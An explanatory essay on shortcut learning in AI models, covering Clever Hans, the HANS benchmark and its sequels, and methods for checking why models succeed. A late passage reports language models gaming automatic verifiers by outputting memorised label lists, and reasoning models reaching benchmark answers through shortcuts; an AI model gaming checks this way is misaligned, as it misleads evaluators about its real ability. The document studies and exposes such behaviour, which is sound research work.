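# "Right for the wrong reasons": checking why an AI model succeeds

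## How a model can succeed for the wrong reason

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. In the early 1900s its owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, showed it to crowds in Berlin, where it answered questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in *Clever Hans* (1911) that the horse was responding to its questioners' body language. Machine-learning researchers have since used the horse's name for a similar fault in AI models. A model can score well on a test by using a rule that happens to fit the test's items, without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The usual technical name for this is shortcut learning. In a 2019 paper on language models, R. Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen called it being "right for the wrong reasons".

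In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, examined Hans and found no trickery. The tests that settled the matter followed in October and November. Pfungst began by varying what the questioner knew. Hans tapped the right number 98% of the time when the questioner knew which numeral was on a card, but only 8% of the time when nobody present knew. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questions were repeated and the questioners knew the sum.

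So Hans was getting the answers from the people. Wearing large blinders, Hans was right in 89% of trials when he could still see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst then watched the questioners and saw that they leaned forward a little after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads very slightly upward when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. Finally, Pfungst gave the cue on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. The book reports 26 such trials with similar results, although some popular accounts say Pfungst never managed this check.

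A horse that counts and a horse that taps until the questioner's head goes up give the same number of taps as long as the questioner knows the answer. At exhibitions the questioner nearly always did, so more shows of the same sort would not have revealed which method the horse was using. Tests of AI models can have the same weakness because of how people usually build the tests.

### Rules that agree on the test

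A classifier is a model that receives an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers collect correctly labeled examples, and a training program gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a measure of error called the loss, so nobody writes the model's rule by hand. To check the result, the developers hold back some of the examples. They usually choose these at random, so that the test items come from the same source as the training items and are collected in the same way. This is called a same-distribution test, or "i.i.d." in the literature, for independent and identically distributed. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with known answers on which researchers score and compare models, have traditionally taken this form.

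A little arithmetic shows what such a test cannot do. Let *f* and *g* be two rules, and let *x* be an item from the common source. The rules can differ in accuracy only through items on which they give different answers, so

|accuracy(*f*) − accuracy(*g*)| ≤ P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)).

If two rules disagree on one item in a thousand, their expected scores differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If they never disagree on items from the source of the test set, adding more items from that source won't separate them. A rule that fits the training data always has rivals. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds.

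### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sorted the rules a model could learn by how broadly each one generalizes, and illustrated this with a toy task. Each image shows a white star or a white moon. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller.

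Most conceivable rules fail on the training images. "Answer 'star' if there is a white pixel" fails because moons have white pixels too. Other rules get every training image right but don't work on new ones, such as a list of the training images with their labels. A same-distribution test, which uses new images from the same source, exposes rules of that kind. Rules based on location or the number of white pixels still pass, because the new images keep the old layout and sizes. A rule based on shape passes too. Shape is the intended solution, meaning the rule or ability that the makers of the test had in mind. Location and pixel count are shortcuts, which are decision rules that work on the benchmark but fail when conditions change in ways that should not matter.

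Telling the rules apart requires an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, whose items differ systematically from the training examples so that the rules give different answers.

| Rule | New images, old layout | Sizes randomised | Positions randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | passes | passes | fails |
| White-pixel count | passes | fails | passes |
| Shape | passes | passes | passes |

Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard three-layer network on the task. It did very well on images similar to its training images but fell to chance when location no longer predicted the label, so it had learned the location rule. If they had randomised only the sizes, the network would have kept its score and could have seemed to be classifying by shape. A changed test can rule out only the shortcuts that the change breaks. The choice of network also matters, because a convolutional network, which detects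 the same local patterns all over an image, could not have used the location shortcut.

### Where shortcuts come from

Geirhos and colleagues name two sources of such success. One is the data, which can contain cues that usually accompany the right answer. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a model that detects grass can do fairly well at detecting cows, but it fails when a cow is on a beach. The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018). They ran a few cow pictures through a commercial labelling service, which found the cow in a pasture with 99% confidence and missed one by the sea. A few pictures prove little, but the researchers also tested the effect of location systematically, using a classifier trained on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It got 19% of new animal pictures wrong at camera sites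 it had seen in training, and 41% wrong at new sites in the same region with the same species. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but a gap remained. This shows that the classifier depended on something about the familiar sites, but it doesn't identify what that was.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two sources of such correlations. Some exist in the world, such as the tendency of waterbirds to spend more time on water than landbirds do. Others come from how the data was collected, as when every waterbird picture in a dataset happens to carry a photographer's signature. Gathering more data from the same source reproduces that source's correlations and only allows them to be estimated more precisely. If the cows were on grass in the first million pictures, they will mostly be on grass in the next ten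 million.

The other source is the learner. A classifier trained in the ordinary way needs only some feature that separates the labels, and once it has one, there is less pressure to find another. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) explain why in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. Under the usual loss, the push that a training example gives to the model's output score shrinks as the model becomes more confident of the right label. In a two-way choice, the push is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that label, so it is 50 times smaller at *p* = 0.99 than at *p* = 0.5. If the background alone is enough to classify most of the bird pictures, those pictures soon have little effect on training. The background is misleading for the few waterbirds on land, but the model can memorise those.

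If this account is right, an objective that does not let the learner stop early should help. Li and colleagues tested one such objective with "generative" classifiers, which learn how probable the entire input is for each label and so have to account for the bird as well as the water. On a standard set of bird pictures, an ordinary classifier scored 89% on a same-distribution test but 32% on its worst combination of bird and background, while the generative classifier scored 97% and 79%. The generative classifier also beat the other methods on the other four changed-distribution benchmarks, though sometimes narrowly. On a set of celebrity portraits, it led the best rival method by half a percentage point.

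According to the 2020 paper, shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 image models with 90 human observers on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and images with added noise. Larger training sets made the biggest difference. Models trained on 14 million to 940 million images, compared with about a million in the standard collection, did far better than the rest, and the best models matched or beat the humans on most of the sets. The humans saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

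The two findings are easier to reconcile if the big collections were also more varied, which seems likely. Li and colleagues explain the progress from scale that way, arguing that sufficiently diverse training data already include conditions that used to be new. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) also suggests that the kind of data matters. Its benchmark covers 124 kinds of misleading correlation in pictures, and the best of 15 models that answer questions about images got 37.1% right. The items came from another model's mistakes, so the selection partly accounts for the low score. The more informative result is that further training on synthetic examples chosen to bring out such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, apparently including on kinds of correlation that the training had not covered.

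### What a shortcut is not

Shortcuts differ from overfitting, though people sometimes call any disappointing result overfitting. An overfitted rule gets the training examples right but fails on new items from the same source, so an ordinary held-out test is enough to find it. A shortcut also works on those new items, so a model that relies on one can top a leaderboard for years.

A model can also succeed because it has already seen the answers. Large language models learn from public text, which may include a benchmark's questions and solutions. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats this contamination separately from shortcut learning, and cites 2024 work by Zhang and colleagues in which models scored higher on public mathematics benchmarks than on equivalent questions that were kept private. A model can have both faults, but fresh questions of the same type expose only memorised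 answers, because the pattern a shortcut relies on is still in the new questions.

A model can also succeed by a sound method that the test's makers never thought of. Suppose a network told stars from moons by counting sharp tips, five on a star and two on a crescent. Few people look at the pictures that way, but the rule would still work if the shapes changed size or position, and its strangeness seems a poor reason to fault it. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine one may want a model that improves on human performance, so a departure from the human rule is not automatically a defect.

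With current models, this last distinction can be hard to make. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes frontier language models that use shortcuts to reach right answers on science benchmarks, and its countermeasures lowered the models' reported accuracy to varying degrees. Such a drop shows that the scores depended partly on the blocked shortcuts, but whether a shortcut was illegitimate depends on what the test was for. For example, working backwards from multiple-choice options defeats the purpose of a test of derivation, but it is sensible for someone who just needs the answer.

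### Whose intention?

Whether a strategy counts as a shortcut depends on what people intended the learner to do. Geirhos and colleagues tell a story about rats that learned their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story is an anecdote with no published study behind it, which one of the paper's authors heard by word of mouth in the early 1990s. Smelling the paint is an excellent way to get through a maze, and it counts as a shortcut only because the experimenters wanted to learn about colour vision.

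The paper concedes that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations. In the same bird pictures, the water in the background is a misleading cue if the task is to name the kind of bird, but it is the evidence if the task is to name the habitat, and the bird is then the misleading cue.

Bell and Wang examined how 287 machine-learning papers used the term "spurious" correlation, the kind that shortcuts rely on. Of these papers, 44% used it for correlations that would not carry over to new data, 36% for those irrelevant to the task, 28% for those that were harmful, and 18% for those a human would not use; a paper could fall into several categories. Only 4% used the statistician's criterion that the correlation is not causal. Even the most common definition is incomplete, because no rule carries over to every possible kind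 of data, so the definition must also specify which changes in the data it covers. In May 2026, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* noted that the field still had no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

The notion of a shortcut is still meaningful, but anyone who says that a model took one has to name the ability in question and the changes it should survive. This was easy for Hans, because von Osten claimed that the horse could do arithmetic, and nobody thinks that a sum depends on the tilt of a questioner's head. The cases of cows and waterbirds are more debatable. Whether the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another is a question much closer to arithmetic, and the 2019 test set called HANS uses that similarity.

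## The 2019 HANS experiment and its sequels

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In 2019 the standard dataset for the task was MNLI, a crowdsourced collection with about 393,000 training examples and a test set drawn from the same distribution. Each pair of sentences is labeled entailment (the hypothesis must be true if the premise is), contradiction or neutral. BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, labeled 84% of the test pairs correctly. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) asked whether BERT and three older models were working out what the sentences meant or just matching words.

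### Three rules that usually work

The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the words still match, but the premise no longer entails the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues described three rules like this word-matching one.

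| Rule | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | A pair on which the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made only of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

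The rules are nested. Any clause of the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and any such run contains only words from the premise. A model that follows the overlap rule therefore gets all three pairs wrong.

These rules work well on MNLI's training set. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right on 89% of the examples it applies to. The other two rules are right about 95% of the time. The 261 exceptions are one training example in 1,500, so a model that gets all of them wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. About half of them (133) have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with another word-based rule and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

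The overlap rule can't account for most of BERT's 84%, because by the same counts only about 0.6% of the training examples have a hypothesis made entirely of the premise's words. HANS therefore tests models on a small part of the task. For the rest, a model needs some other method, which might be a looser rule (the more words shared, the more likely entailment is), cues in the hypothesis alone, or some real grasp of meaning.

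### The test

HANS stands for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates, ten for each rule, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. Half of the templates produce true entailments, such as "Angry tourists helped the lawyer", which entails "Tourists helped the lawyer". The other half produce pairs on which the rule fails. In all 30,000 pairs, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, so a model that follows the overlap rule always answers "entailment" and scores 100% on the first half and 0% on the second.

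The researchers used two controls to rule out simpler explanations for a model's answers. First, the sentences mostly describe people doing things that any of them might do, because a pair like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" would let a model answer from the knowledge that books don't read. Second, the researchers used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction the test needs. Otherwise a model might fail on "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" just because it had never seen "believed" followed by a clause.

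All four models were trained on MNLI. BERT had first learned from a very large body of general text, so its MNLI training was fine-tuning, meaning further training on one task. HANS has only two labels, so the researchers counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". Each group of three HANS scores in the table is for the overlap, subsequence and constituent pairs, in that order.

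| Model | Input | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | words without order | 72% | 99, 100, 97% | 1, 2, 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | words in sequence | 77% | 98, 100, 99% | 1, 2, 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | grammatical tree | 67% | 96, 96, 93% | 2, 6, 11% | 51% |
| BERT | words with positions, after general pretraining | 84% | 95, 99, 98% | 16, 4, 16% | 55% |

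The last column is the average of the six HANS scores, which cover 5,000 pairs each. For BERT it is (95 + 99 + 98 + 16 + 4 + 16) / 6, or about 55%. BERT averaged 97% on the entailment pairs and 12% on the non-entailment pairs. A model that guessed would score about 50% on each label, and one that always followed the overlap rule would score 100% on entailment and 0% on non-entailment. Both would average about 50%, so the average alone can't distinguish guessing from following the rule. McCoy and colleagues wrote that all the models did "substantially below chance" on HANS, but this is true only of the non-entailment half.

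A model that always answered "entailment" would produce the same pattern, but it would get only about a third of MNLI right. So something about the HANS pairs led to that answer, most likely the matching words.

### "Consistent with" the rules

In the body of the paper, McCoy and colleagues say only that the models' behavior was "consistent with" the three rules, though the abstract goes a little further. The caution is justified because HANS records a model's answers, not how it reached them. BERT's answers also don't fit any one of the rules exactly. Among the non-entailed overlap pairs, it got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and" ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor"). It got none right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. BERT also did worse on the subsequence pairs than on the constituent pairs, although the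 constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule. It may have learned a rule with exceptions, or some of the sentences may be harder.

The conclusion is firmer for Decomposable Attention because the model has no information about word order, so it cannot distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge."

HANS is harder than MNLI for ordinary readers as well as for models, but the readers made a different kind of mistake. Ninety-five crowd workers got 76% of a HANS sample right, even after the researchers had dropped 105 people who failed easy control questions. Three linguists got 97%. Another study had found that the same kind of crowd workers got 92% on MNLI. On HANS, the crowd workers got 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments right, whereas people who were matching words would have made nearly all their mistakes on the non-entailments.

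### Retraining on the exceptions

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs, built on the same 30 templates, to the MNLI training set, making it about 8% larger. After retraining, BERT scored 100% on all six groups of HANS pairs, and its accuracy on MNLI did not fall. ESIM did almost as well. Decomposable Attention still classified only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs correctly, as expected for a model that doesn't use word order.

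A model could reach 100% by memorising which template goes with which answer. To check for this, the researchers retrained the models with some templates left out, then tested them on the missing ones. BERT did very well on some of these, going from 0% to 100% on subject-object swaps and from 1% to 93% on sentences like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" (which does not entail that the senator saw the actor).

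BERT got 0% of passive non-entailments right when the training set had none, and 0% of passive entailments right when it had none of those, although it had scored nearly 100% on passive entailments before any retraining. In both cases the added passives all had one label, and BERT seems to have learned to give that label to every passive. Something similar happened when the researchers left out the pairs whose hypothesis repeats an opening clause, such as "Unless the senators ran" (which does not entail that they ran) or "Because the banker ran" (which does entail that he ran). BERT got 100% of the "unless" type right but only 3% of the "because" type. This means that it was answering "non-entailment" to nearly all of them, so the 100% is not evidence that it understood "unless".

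The last check used comparisons from another research group's dataset, such as whether "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" still holds with the animals swapped. On pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, the added training raised BERT's score from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The researchers guess that long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short. What BERT learned carried over to new words and a new construction, but only to a limited extent.

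### Data, architecture or luck

The retraining results suggest that BERT failed largely because of its training data, since the same model did well once enough of its training examples contradicted the rules. Yoav Goldberg had also found in 2019 that this version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. So BERT probably had the information it needed to handle the subject-object swaps, but training on MNLI had rarely required it to use that information.

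But architecture also mattered. SPINN, which receives each sentence as a grammatical tree, did better than ESIM and Decomposable Attention on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs after training on the same data. Apparently, a model with more grammar built in learns more from a few exceptions. BERT's advantage over the older models is harder to explain, because it differed from them in both design and the amount of text it was trained on.

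Random variation in training also affected the results. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of the small final layer that chooses a label. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19%.

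The 0% in the first experiment was therefore partly due to chance, but the general finding held up. The best copy got only 55% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, and no copy got above 14% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs or 24% on the non-entailed constituent pairs. McCoy and colleagues think that training can reach many different solutions that fit MNLI about equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a copy reaches. MNLI scores would have been almost no help in finding which of the 100 copies handled swaps better.

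BERT still fails in this way when researchers train it as they did in 2019. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning. A new method for finding and suppressing shortcuts raised the HANS score to 63.8% and lowered the MNLI score by about one point.

### Larger models

As language models grew quickly after 2019, people increasingly gave them tasks in a prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples, instead of fine-tuning them. This removes one source of shortcuts, because the model doesn't train on MNLI's thousands of lopsided examples. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports HANS results for a model with 530 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The model scored 70.2% with two solved examples in the prompt, while the much smaller GPT-2 never got significantly above chance. The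 larger model had a strong general leaning towards one label, and correcting for it raised the score to 78.6%, so some errors that looked like word matching may have come from this leaning.

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten models eight MNLI examples and then 600 HANS pairs. They also tried examples that worked through the grammar in words before giving the answer. The table shows accuracy for five models, first on entailments and then on non-entailments.

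| Model | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56%, 82% | 99%, 2% |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92%, 81% | 97%, 59% |
| GPT-4 | 97%, 64% | 97%, 58% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100%, 39% | 100%, 46% |
| Llama 2 | 94%, 68% | 98%, 51% |

GPT-4's direct answers average about 80% accuracy, far better than BERT's, but its mistakes skew in the same direction. Writing out their reasoning made eight of the ten models less accurate on non-entailments. GPT-4's six-point drop could be partly noise, since it is based on 300 pairs, but GPT-3's drop is too large for that. GPT-3 went from a fairly mixed record to almost exactly the results the overlap rule predicts.

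*DecodingTrust* (2023) reports results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on six HANS sentence types, with no examples in the prompt. GPT-4 scored 100% on passives, where BERT had got every non-entailment wrong, and 95% or more on three other types. On clauses that follow a verb, such as "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted", it scored 58%, with an 84-point gap in accuracy between the two labels, which works out at 100% on one and 16% on the other.

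The table of results doesn't show which label was which. In a further trial, examples that linked this sentence type with non-entailment widened GPT-4's gap to 98 points, and examples that linked it with entailment narrowed the gap to 66, as one would expect if GPT-4 was already answering "non-entailment" too often. It probably failed to infer that the students ran even from "The professors knew that the students ran", the opposite of the overlap rule's mistake. GPT-3.5 had a similar gap, but the same trial suggests that it leaned towards "entailment". The two models were therefore probably making opposite errors, despite having nearly the same score on these sentences (59% and 58%).

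Min, Yang and Wein (2025) reported in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI without examples. Adding a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised the HANS score to 87% but lowered the MNLI score to 75%. Min and colleagues traced the improvement to the diagrams exaggerating small differences between sentences, which pushed GPT-4o towards answering "non-entailment" more often. So a model can improve on HANS for the wrong reason too. The improvement also suggests that some of GPT-4o's original mistakes were false entailments.

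### Newer models

The frontier models of 2025 and 2026 appear to have no published HANS scores, and developers have mostly stopped reporting this kind of test. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that among the big language-model releases only GPT-3's had included an NLI benchmark. In their own tests, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with even one. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a newer score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model by current standards. Without a split by label, it's impossible to tell whether Gemma was guessing or matching words.

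The best recent evidence comes from tests that apply the idea behind HANS to other shortcuts. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested models on nested sentences. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a model can work out who chased whom from the grammar, or it can rely on knowing that dogs chase cats. Such knowledge doesn't help with "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". The sentences have up to six nested clauses, and the easiest questions are about things like what the dog did.

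At six levels of nesting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 80.9% of the easy questions correctly when the sentences were plausible and 43.0% when they were implausible. With its step-by-step reasoning mode on, it scored 94.6% and 91.9%. In the 2023 HANS results, by contrast, written reasoning mostly made performance worse. One likely reason is that developers had since trained models specifically to reason at length, whereas the 2023 models were imitating a few examples in a prompt.

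Reasoning didn't remove the gap between plausible and implausible sentences everywhere. It remained on the medium questions, which ask, for example, what "the entity that was chased" did. At six levels without reasoning, Claude scored 55.7% on plausible sentences and 57.4% on implausible ones. With reasoning, it scored 84.1% and 71.0%.

The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of sentences share a grammatical pattern but not their vocabulary. Some of the implausible ones, such as "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied", string together verbs and prepositions that are hard to separate regardless of what the reader knows about the world. This could account for part of the gap. The human comparison had only 24 volunteers, who read one sentence each, so it is too small to settle the question.

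Syllogisms make a simpler test, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on whether its conclusion is believable. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), six models judged validity with more than 95% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.6%, and its answers matched the believability of the arguments only 51.7% of the time, so it was not relying on what sounded true. Yet on the nested sentences, Gemini 2.5 Flash without its reasoning mode had a median gap of 22.6 points between plausible and implausible content, so its success with syllogisms would have been a poor guide to its performance on complicated sentences.

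## Other ways to find out why a model succeeds

A controlled experiment like HANS requires a good guess about which shortcut the model uses and a task simple enough that test examples can be written from templates. Researchers often have neither. They can instead withhold information that the task requires, cancel out a suspected cue, test the model on data from a different source, or examine how the model produced its answers.

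| Method | What a bad result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold needed information | Right answers are possible without it | Whether a model that has the information uses it |
| Cancel a suspected cue | The score depended on the cue | Whether the model could learn the task from better data |
| Move to data from elsewhere | The score depended on something local | What that was |
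| Read the worked solution | The written argument doesn't support the answer | Whether the model could have argued soundly, and whether the text matches how it found the answer |

### Withholding information

A classifier given only the hypothesis should not be able to tell whether it follows from the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 54% right on MNLI and 67% on SNLI, an older dataset whose premises are photo captions, while always choosing the most common label gets about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and did better than always choosing the most common label on six.

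The clues came from the crowd workers, who saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. They could quickly write a contradiction by adding "not" or "nobody", an entailment by changing "dogs" to "animals", and a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose, such as "to catch a stick".

These results show that a model could do fairly well while ignoring the premise, but not that ordinary models ignore it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, checked this with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They edited 600 examples so that the right label changed while the sentence containing the clues stayed the same. For instance, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field, but follows when the premise is set in the Sahara instead. RoBERTa got between 75% and 90% right in seven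 of the eight groups of edits, and 42% in the other. So it was mostly using the premise, even though a version trained without premises had scored 70% on SNLI. A broader follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that whether models use the whole input depends on the task and the data.

Researchers can also train a model normally and remove the information only at test time. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that BERT fell to 35.5% on MNLI without the premises, and takes this as a sign that BERT wasn't exploiting the clues. This is weak evidence, because a model trained on pairs of sentences may give the same label every time when one is missing.

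A high score is more informative. CLadder is a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, and current models often get over 90% of them right. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* removed probabilities needed to calculate the answers, and frontier models still scored 11 to 21 points better than guessing. The models had probably picked up patterns in how the program writes its questions, although general knowledge could have helped with questions about everyday things.

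### Cancelling a cue

Niven and Kao (2019) were suspicious of their own good result in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. Their task gives a claim and a reason, and the model must choose which of two statements makes the reason support the claim. If the claim is that you should take an umbrella and the reason is that it's raining, the model should choose "it is bad to get wet" over "it is good to get wet". BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people.

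In 64% of the dataset, only one of the two statements contained the word "not", and choosing that statement was right 61% of the time. Given only the two statements, without the claim or reason, BERT got 71% in its best run. Niven and Kao say that cues in the claims and reasons account for the other six points, but they calculate this by adding up gains between best runs. In the median run, adding the claim or the reason made BERT less accurate.

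Their second test is much stronger. They added a copy of every test item with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that each statement was right once and wrong once. This made word cues in the statements useless. BERT's best run fell to 53%, with an average of 50%, which is good evidence that its success had depended on the cues. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That is fair for BERT after training on these 1,210 examples, but the test doesn't show what BERT could have learned from a larger or better set.

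In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient), Benjamin Heinzerling suggested making such checks routine, along with shuffling the words and replacing the nouns at random. Until a dataset had passed these checks, researchers would make claims only about the dataset, not the task.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, applied a similar idea to newer models. In their puzzles, the model is given descriptions of some trains, told which ones go east, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". An automatic checker that looks only at the resulting labels also accepts a list of the eastbound trains. The researchers therefore renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, because renaming makes a list fail but doesn't affect a general rule. They found no lists from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, but found some from the GPT-5 family.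 GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting and 84 at its high one.

Helff and colleagues blame training that rewards whatever an automatic checker accepts. They tested this by training two copies of a model with different checkers. The copy whose checker looked only at the labels learned to exploit it, while the other copy did not.

### Moving to data from elsewhere

When nobody has a particular cue in mind, the simplest check is to test the model on data from somewhere new. The best-known cases are chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital, which Zech and colleagues described in 2018 and DeGrave and colleagues in 2021. If one hospital sees far more cases of a disease than another, an image's source helps predict the diagnosis, but only for images from those hospitals.

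*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) gives an example with Urdu fake news. In one collection, the fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. A model trained on it had an F1 score of 0.929 on held-out articles (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). On a second collection, where half the articles were real, it called 99.7% of them fake.

Haroon reports an average F1 score of 0.005 across both labels there. But those predictions would give an average of about a third, so 0.005 is probably the score for the "real" label alone. Either way, the model was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

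A fall like this doesn't identify the cause, because the two collections also differ in subject, with more politics in one and more cricket and films in the other. Length is still the most likely explanation. Both real and fake articles in the second collection average 160 to 170 words, and a model that judges by length would call nearly all of them fake.

### Reading the worked solution

Current models usually write out a solution, so one can also examine how they reached their answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, published in August 2026 by Xuan Ren and colleagues at Alibaba, is the largest such study considered here. It covers 3,528 answers by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

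Ren and colleagues call a solution hacked if it reaches the right answer through a shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. They ask whether the shortcut replaces an essential step, whether it bypasses the ability being tested or is another legitimate way of using it, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

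One clear case involves a problem about the shape of a hanging elastic rope. The model got stuck on the derivation, recalled that the answer was a parabola, wrote "I've seen this" and added a two-line justification.

Ren and colleagues' main mathematical example is less convincing. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the search replaced "the intended number-theoretic derivation" and the model only checked that its candidate matched.

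But a match is conclusive, because every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so no other six primes could have that product. The reasoning therefore establishes the answer by the standard of their own third question, and their guidelines allow trying candidates when that is an accepted method and the check is conclusive. They don't say what the intended derivation was. Trying candidates looks like a good method here, and calling it a hack brings back the problem of who decides what a test is meant to require.

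### What the audit found

Nobody could read thousands of solutions at this level by hand, so the researchers used a panel of three AI judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. To calibrate the panel, 21 experts with doctorates labeled 300 solutions as hacked or clean, with one expert per solution. The researchers used 180 of these to refine the judges' instructions and kept 120 for a final test. A solution normally counted as hacked if at least two of the three judges flagged it. If one of the judges had written the solution, it did not vote, and both of the others had to flag it.

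The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Part of the rise comes from the choice of models, since only leading models were tested on the easy problems. But the rate still rises steeply with just the strongest version from each model family, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

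The study also gives each model an adjusted score that counts only answers that are right and unflagged. These are six of the eleven models.

| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers flagged | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
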